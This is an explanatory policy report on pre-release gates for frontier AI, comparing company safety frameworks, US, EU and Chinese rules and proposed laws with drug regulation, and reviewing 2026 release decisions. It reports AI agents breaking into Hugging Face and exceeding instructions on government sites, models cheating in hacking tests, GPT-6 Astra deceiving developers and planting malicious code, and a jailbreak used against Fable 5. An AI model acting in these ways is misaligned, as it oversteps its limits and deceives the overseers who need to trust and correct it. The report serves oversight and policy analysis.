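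This works only if buyers cannot judge the product themselves and the gate blocks bad products. Prescription drugs fit the first condition well because, as Seidman explains, patients rely on doctors to choose, and doctors rely heavily on what the manufacturer tells them. A gate that approved everything after a pause would add the $10 cost and leave the price at $50.

Private evaluators can't easily create this trust. Peltzman notes that buyers may doubt an evaluator whom the manufacturer pays, while an evaluator who sells its findings to buyers can't stop them from sharing the results for free. A public gate could solve both problems. If the 1962 law had done so, demand for new drugs should have risen.

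Peltzman found the opposite. New drugs' average first-year share of the markets they entered fell from 10.7% before the law to 6.4% after it, while their price relative to older drugs stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the stricter gate did not raise initial demand for new drugs in the 1960s. It is weaker evidence on whether gates create trust in general, because drugs already had to pass a safety review before 1962 and thalidomide had just frightened the public.

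Even when a safety gate leads buyers to trust the whole industry, each company has a reason to want an exemption for itself, because it could then sell to those buyers immediately while its rivals wait.

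## What must a frontier AI model pass before release, and what would proposed laws add?

No US law makes a company wait for permission before it releases a frontier model. The company's own leaders decide, under safety rules they wrote. State laws require large developers to publish those rules, and a voluntary federal scheme gives the government up to 30 days with some models before release. The European Union can order a model off its market, usually after release. China is stricter on paper, because a company can't release a chatbot to the public there until a regulator has registered it.

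| Gate | Binding? | Length | Who can stop a release | Default on expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Mostly a promise | No fixed length | The company's leaders | No time limit to expire |
| US order of June 2026 | No | Up to 30 days | The company, or the government using other powers | Release may go ahead |
| State laws (California, New York, Illinois) | Yes, in New York from January 2027 | No wait | No state official | No time limit to expire |
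| EU AI Act | Yes | No wait | European Commission, usually after release | No time limit to expire |
| Chinese registration | Yes | No fixed length, commonly months | The internet regulator | Service stays blocked |

### Company safety frameworks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", the employee in charge of carrying out the safety framework, make the final decision. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, they judge whether the company's risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. But both must approve the assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

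Anthropic publishes these assessments every three to six months, each covering all its public models together. A new model gets its own analysis if it is significantly more capable than earlier ones. The policy requires outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if an assessment covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, but the policy does not require Anthropic to delay a release until they do.

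A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that goes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress. For such models, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations:

- If it clearly has the lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it loses the lead.
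- If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them has weak safeguards, although commercial pressure is probably strongest then. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its leaders. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy promised a pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic now argues that if one careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a reasonable argument for a rule that binds every company, but Anthropic's own rule still protects the public least in a close race.

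OpenAI's safety framework has firmer conditions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous ability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and can recommend more tests or stronger protection, but OpenAI's leadership decides. The group's role is much like that of a drug trial's monitoring committee, except that its members work for the company.

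OpenAI began rewriting these rules in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). During internal testing, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A gate placed only at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reported early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the Critical level for hacking.

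OpenAI has since proposed an earlier gate, during training. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) may continue. The company was still working on a framework to turn this into rules. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate controls for each stage: sealed-off test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse after public release.

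Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one needs a *safety case*, a written argument that the risk is acceptable. One of the company's governance bodies must accept the safety case before general release. That version also extended the review to some large-scale internal uses, because a model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous before any customer sees it.

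### The US order covers hacking skills, and its details are secret

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would apparently not qualify.

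Under the White House order, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The draft order had allowed 90 days. The order sets no interval between the release to partners and the release to the public, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. It also contains no instructions for what the government should do if it finds a problem.

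The order states that this scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licence this way, because the order cites no statute that would allow one and the courts would quickly have intervened. But the restriction applies only to the order's own scheme, not to other powers such as export controls, which the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models ten days after the order. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* had already called the scheme a licensing requirement in practice.

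On August 3, an official confirmed that the detailed framework was finished but did not say what it contained, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House discussed it with companies the next day. It had still not published the text in October, as Conner noted, so outsiders cannot tell what a company agrees to by taking part, or whether the government treats all companies alike.

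Under an older voluntary arrangement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release, but it can't block a release either. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access since 2024, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

### What the state laws require

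California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a report on each new model no later than its release. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

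California's law mainly gives the state some power to enforce promises that used to be voluntary. If a large developer publishes a rule against releasing a certain kind of model and then releases one, the state can take it to court. But the developer chooses the rule, and can weaken it later as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine is also small for a company with billions in revenue.

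The law may not require a company to follow its best-known safety policy. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and keeps a separate framework for complying with SB 53, so violating the policy would not necessarily break the law.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

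Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. None of the three states requires an official's approval before a release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by a Washington think tank, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This probably explains why companies accept these laws readily. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it even asked for more detail about tests and warned that a threshold based on computing power could miss some powerful models.

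### Europe can withdraw a model, and China registers it first

The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive while the model is still in training. The developer must also test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice normally give the Commission a safety report by the time they release a model.

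The law sets no minimum wait before release and does not require the Commission's approval. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself and, if it finds a serious risk, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, far more than California's maximum for a single violation.

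In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening the Act, mainly by postponing its rules for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring. The proposal left the duties for the most capable general-purpose models largely unchanged.

China's rules, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. In practice, the requirement covers most public chatbots. The rules set no deadline for decisions, and registration has commonly taken months. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year. It publishes the services it has accepted but not those it has refused, so the figures don't show how strict the review is.

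Technical guidance from 2024 set exact pass marks. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must draw at least 1,000 of them for a test, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon lacked criteria this clear. But the tests deal mostly with political content, discrimination and other harmful answers, so a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computers.

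### OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals

Both companies published plans for a federal law in June 2026, and a bill in the House of Representatives followed in July.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | Government evaluation before release | Company tests, with regular outside review | Licensed verifier assesses the largest companies |
| Minimum wait | Until the evaluation ends or its time runs out | None | None |
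| Stop authority | None | An agency, perhaps through the courts | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Default on expiry | Release may go ahead | No fixed period | Model may return unless the Secretary issues a new order |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain what it did about them. Congress would set a time limit, and if CAISI missed it because it lacked staff, hardware or other resources, the developer could release the model without penalty.

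This resembles the rule for new chemicals before 2016. Under OpenAI's plan, Congress could weaken the gate by underfunding CAISI. The time limit protects companies from an agency that never finishes its review, and the plan would at least make every company show its model to the evaluator. A warning that the developer has to publish might also be hard to ignore, especially since OpenAI wants companies to remain liable for severe harm. But the developer, which stands to earn money from the release, would still decide whether to act on the warning.

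*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concludes that most of what the plan needs to work has yet to be built, and that much of this work falls to policymakers. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI repeats the call for pre-release evaluations and promises further proposals on slowing the pace of development.

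Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The detailed plan is more cautious than this comparison suggests. An airliner stays on the ground until the FAA has certified its design. Under the framework that Anthropic (2026) published, a developer could release a model unless an agency had found one of four faults:

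- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers several ways to restrain the agency, which lawmakers could combine. Congress could require the agency to go to court for each remedy, as the government does to block a merger. It could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Officials convinced that a model was dangerous could then not act if the developer and a properly chosen evaluator disagreed with them.

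Still, the third fault on the list would make a rushed evaluation grounds for blocking a release, whereas under OpenAI's plan lack of time is a reason to allow one.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from California Republican Jay Obernolte, would license private "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh the risk of catastrophe. This is close to the FDA's test for a drug, but it applies to the company's general practices rather than to each new model, and developers could release models without waiting for a verifier.

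A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. The bill defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Secretary's power would also cover development and internal use, so it could apply to a model like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

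The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency, the order could come first. It would then run as follows:

1. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing.
3. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of that request.
4. The order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.

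If the company asked for a hearing on day 10 and the decision took the full 30 days, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, so a model could be off the market for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal with new findings or let the model return. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

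At the hearing, the government would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary who issued the order would also decide the hearing or pick the officer who conducts it, which weakens this protection for the company. Except for constitutional claims, a court could review the order only after it became final, and only to check that it was lawful and not arbitrary.

The bill does get an important detail right, because the model would stay suspended throughout the dispute and the company would lose money until it ended. Makena's manufacturer, by contrast, kept selling its drug while it argued. The bill's main weakness is that its stop authority covers only emergencies. A model that nobody had tested properly could still go on sale, because a lack of evidence would not count as an imminent catastrophe.

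The bill would also replace state rules. States could no longer impose new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, says this part is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI also wants a single national system. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own plan.

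### Would these rules protect the largest companies?

Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and months of testing more easily than small ones, so a gate may keep new rivals out. The proposals exempt small developers to avoid this. Anthropic's plan covers a company only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. The FRONTIER Act requires reports from anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but requires audits and verifiers only for bigger companies.

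As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model may need less computing power and fall below such thresholds. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so over time it could miss more dangerous models. Anthropic suggests eventually adding a threshold based on what a model can do.

The objection is stronger against the August framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Small companies that haven't seen the rules can't prepare for the review. Publishing them, except for details that would help attackers, would solve much of this problem without weakening the review.

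Incumbents could also benefit by writing weak rules for themselves. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) notes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the three leading developers have each published a blueprint for federal law. It complains that no law or proposal requires a developer's precautions to be adequate for the risks. The FRONTIER Act comes closest because a verifier would have to judge whether the precautions are adequate, but the verifier could not stop a release if they were inadequate.

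### Could a president misuse the power to stop a model?

The James Madison Institute warns that a gate for AI "will inevitably become a tool of political power". It would rather have companies voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. But voluntary schemes can be misused too. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, while refusing the Democrats. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model to help a rival in which his family has invested. No one has shown that either has happened, but such abuses would be hard to detect under an unpublished framework.

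A law that required written reasons and equal treatment, and allowed court review, would probably be harder to abuse than private requests from the White House. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final orders and to notify Congress of every order within three days. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and export controls imposed for that reason would be unenforceable. An administration could still claim a different reason, and the company would have to persuade a court that the claim was false.

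The bill could itself be misused. The Commerce Secretary is a political appointee who must consult the department's AI security official but can ignore the advice, and a provisional order could last 45 days without ordinary court review. If 90 days is longer than an AI company's product cycle, 45 days could be enough to ruin a launch. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a week or two would reduce this risk, though the judge might lift an order that was needed.

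### Who would do the evaluations?

None of these plans can work at full scale soon because there are too few qualified evaluators. ARI says a private market for independent checks does not yet exist, and Anthropic largely concedes this in its proposal. The FRONTIER Act would have federal auditors report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent of the industry.

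Under the FRONTIER Act, a shortage of verifiers would not delay releases, but the largest companies might struggle to hire one or might all use the same one.

The few evaluators that exist may also depend on the companies they assess. The FRONTIER Act would have each large developer hire its own verifier, creating the same conflict of interest as with Boeing's delegated examiners. However, a verifier would work for a separate organisation and could lose its licence for poor work. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which might persuade more firms to enter the business but would also reduce their legal risk from a careless assessment.

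Anthropic suggests it would be better for the industry to pay into a common fund and for an agency to assign highly rated evaluators at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Companies could then no longer choose the most lenient evaluator. ARI proposes that the government do the checking at first and hand it over gradually if a healthy private market develops. That would avoid relying on firms that don't exist yet, but Congress would have to pay for the staff.

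## Have the gates on AI releases held?

In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market for 19 days. In September OpenAI cancelled a model due for release in October, because the model had done badly in safety tests. The gates on AI releases can therefore stop a model even when stopping is expensive. But the record is short, and most of it comes from companies describing their own decisions.

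| Date | Case | Known cost or gain | Who documents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI fits GPT-4o's safety tests into a week | Launch on the planned date | Unnamed staff, and OpenAI in part |
| April 2025 | OpenAI gives some testers only days | Faster releases | Unnamed testers and staff |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Freedom to keep up with rivals | Anthropic |
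| June 12 to July 1, 2026 | US order takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market | 19 days without Anthropic's strongest models | Both sides for the order, mainly Anthropic for the evidence |
| June 26 to July 8, 2026 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | At least 12 days' delay to the broad launch | OpenAI for the request, Axios for the clearance |
| August to September 2026 | OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra | Two-week training pause and other delays | OpenAI |
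| September 28, 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No October launch | OpenAI |

### Short tests and escape clauses

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed employees, that the company's leaders had set the launch date in advance and that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The company said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful.

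In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, again from unnamed sources, that some testers of OpenAI's newest models had only days to test them. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had about six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Automation does help, since a computer can run thousands of tests overnight, but one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

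Calendar time alone is a poor measure of how thorough a review is, since many skilled testers may find more in a few weeks than a handful would in six months. Before launching Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic worked for several weeks with outside testers and the US and British governments, who by Anthropic's count spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards.

OpenAI itself documented another gate failure, from April 2025. An update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users and encourage their bad ideas. Some expert testers had told the company beforehand that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because other tests looked fine and trial users liked it. The company withdrew the update within days and later called the release a mistake. It could probably act that quickly because it only had to restore the previous version.

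That same month, OpenAI said it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception in a footnote. The reasoning is that holding back a dangerous ability protects nobody once people can get it elsewhere. This makes sense for one company, but if every company has such a clause, the first careless release can lead all of them to relax their safeguards.

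### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

As far as the public knows, Anthropic never paused under its original 2023 safety framework, but the framework affected at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. Its main argument was about less careful rivals, but it also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped. It added that some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the best state-backed hackers, might be more than any single company could build. Anthropic replaced the promise with regular public risk reports and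 a list of safety goals.

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had seen an early draft. Painter told Time magazine that the change was understandable, but worried that danger could now grow gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety published a harsher statement, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's organisers cited the February decision and complained that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first.

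Anthropic went public the next day. It sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest offering on record, according to the Associated Press, and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Investors might have paid less for a company that had promised to stop under certain conditions, but no one can tell from the share price how much less. A pause would now also cost public shareholders money.

Anthropic dropped this promise before keeping it required a major sacrifice, so nobody can know whether the company would have kept it. If the company could not have kept it, the promise had little value.

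### OpenAI delays one Astra and cancels the next

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical, its highest level for hacking. The company said it would slow work on the model until the right safeguards were in place, as its safety framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This may have been the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model because of its hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes.

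OpenAI was already holding back other work because of the Hugging Face break-in. It had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the AI activity it monitors.

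On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks, and they could cheat by attacking the systems around them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of runs without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. In other tests, people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, up from 59% for the earlier model. It still failed to refuse about one in 12, although OpenAI had further safeguards for requests the model didn't refuse. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

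OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra a few days later, Fortune (2026) reports, about a month after the first warning.

OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet, meaning the one most likely to do what people intend and stay within its limits. Less than four weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model invented identities to deceive developers and inserted malicious code into shared software projects. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

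The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests put the model in different situations. But they show the weakness of a gate where the company chooses the tests, because a model can pass them all and still behave badly in a situation the company didn't try.

The institute's report came out on September 28, the same day OpenAI confirmed it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that it had become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence is useful to customers,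 so OpenAI was giving up something it could have sold.

The announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. OpenAI has not said how much revenue it lost. The damage was probably limited, because the company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and planned to build later versions from the same base model as GPT-6.1. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with a safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17. Customers therefore waited about two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade than OpenAI had planned.

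Some people will always suspect that a company calls its product dangerous to make it sound powerful. Jackson expected this complaint and answered that many people in the industry sincerely fear the technology and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of danger.

A better reason for caution is that much of the pressure on OpenAI that month was to slow down. On September 25 it disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites, and within hours it paused training for the second time in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Lawmakers were demanding a slowdown, although President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". After these events, releasing a model that deceived its users might have hurt OpenAI more than shelving it. The decision to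 shelve it is therefore good evidence that the company's gate can work, but weaker evidence that it can withstand commercial pressure.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks no private company should make it. Companies that trail the leaders have even stronger reasons to ignore bad test results. After OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data, the company reportedly didn't tell officials for weeks.

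### The government halts Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed and was available only to selected customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

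The order didn't require Anthropic to shut the models down for Americans, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But the company cut off everyone that day because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, GovCon Wire explains.

The government was apparently concerned about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. The technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

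Anthropic obeyed but objected that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that the best anyone can do is make jailbreaks narrow or hard to find and watch for attacks. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process set by law.

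Access came back in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department cited "significant progress" in its talks with Anthropic and cleared Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to steps that would make Fable 5 harder to misuse for hacking. The company also set out criteria for rating how serious a jailbreak is, such as how easily an attacker could turn it into a weapon, and invited outside researchers to report new jailbreaks.

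Anthropic has not published what the 19 days cost it. It says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Businesses that had built the model into their software had to switch to another, though Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### GPT-5.6 waits for clearance

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Instead, it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

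This is roughly the sequence in the June executive order, but the government did not finish the detailed rules until August, so OpenAI was following a request rather than a written procedure. The government has not published what it examined during those 12 days. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, also presents the decision as giving in.

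### Did stop authority work, or was it arbitrary?

The gate arguably worked. The government thought that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards, and the model was offline within hours. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that it came back once the company had added more safeguards. The models stayed offline during the talks, which gave Anthropic a strong incentive to settle quickly. Makena's manufacturer did not have that incentive and held out for years.

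The order also looks arbitrary. If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, the government restricted one company's model for an ability that a rival's model already offered. The order fit the problem poorly, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Nextgov reports that many AI and security experts were confused about what made these two models uniquely risky. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which adds to the doubt.

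Both readings can be true, since an official can find a real weakness and still treat one company more harshly than another. The public evidence somewhat favours the second reading, but most of it comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. The government may also have had information it could not share. A written explanation, even months later, would help settle the matter.

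GPT-5.6 is harder to judge because we don't know what officials were looking for during the 12-day delay. The delay was short, and it let the government look at a powerful model before the public could use it. But we can't say whether officials found what they were looking for, or whether they would have refused to clear the model if they had.

### How often has regulation delayed a model?

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares when each model reached the EU and UK with when it reached the United States. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its models in the EU and 15% in the UK.

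The study lists 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Another nine seem to have had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. These figures appear to count a model twice if it was late in both places, because 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68.

The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Most of the regulatory delays had little to do with safety tests. The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any model. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study period, when the European Commission could not yet enforce them.

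The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model. British users never had to wait for the top-ranked one. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, but developers there could build on the model from the first day. Delays also became less common, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model was late in either market.

The 56 cases are judgements based on public sources, and companies may prefer to blame a regulator rather than admit that a product wasn't ready. The comparison with the United States also can't detect delays that affect every country at once, such as the weeks OpenAI spent strengthening Astra's safeguards. The study suggests that US national security concerns may now limit Europeans' access to frontier models more than European regulation does.

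### What the four tests show

The first sign of a working gate is that the people in charge sometimes refuse a release. OpenAI and the US government both did so in 2026, and Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to selected partners that spring. But nobody can calculate a refusal rate, because companies may drop models without telling anyone, and GovAI's 375 cases include only models that came out somewhere.

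AI companies don't routinely publish when they finished testing a model or when they decided to release it, so researchers can't check for a rush like the one before the FDA's deadlines. The closest evidence is whether a company keeps its launch date when test results are bad or incomplete. According to unnamed staff, OpenAI kept its date for GPT-4o in 2024. It later gave up its October launch date for GPT-6.1. Two decisions more than two years apart are too few to show that the company has changed.

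It is also too early to tell whether models released under pressure fail more often. Unlike drugs, AI models have no standard record of safety problems after release, and companies and outside testers look for different things. The British results for GPT-6 Astra are worrying, but OpenAI had delayed that model for extra safety work, so it is not a simple example of a rushed release.

The record looks best on the fourth test, whether anyone will halt a product when doing so is expensive. Anthropic lost its strongest models for 19 days, and OpenAI gave up a launch on the eve of its biggest event of the year. But both companies still had other models to sell, and all the expensive stops came between June and September 2026, when politicians and the press were watching closely. The evidence would be stronger if a company held back its only competitive model in a year with less scrutiny, while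 a rival was taking its customers.

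## How does the evidence at an AI gate differ from that for a drug or an aircraft?

Officials deciding whether to approve a drug or an aircraft can compare the test results with a standard that existed before the tests began. The people deciding whether to release a frontier model rarely have such a standard, so they have to judge from the results of dozens of tests, many of them new, whether the model is safe enough.

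### Trials, failure rates and system cards

The main evidence for a drug is a randomised trial. Before it starts, the company chooses an *endpoint*, the outcome that will count, such as whether patients are alive after a year. This stops the company from measuring twenty outcomes and reporting only the one that looks good. Researchers then randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison group. If the two groups' results differ by more than luck can easily explain, the drug is probably the reason.

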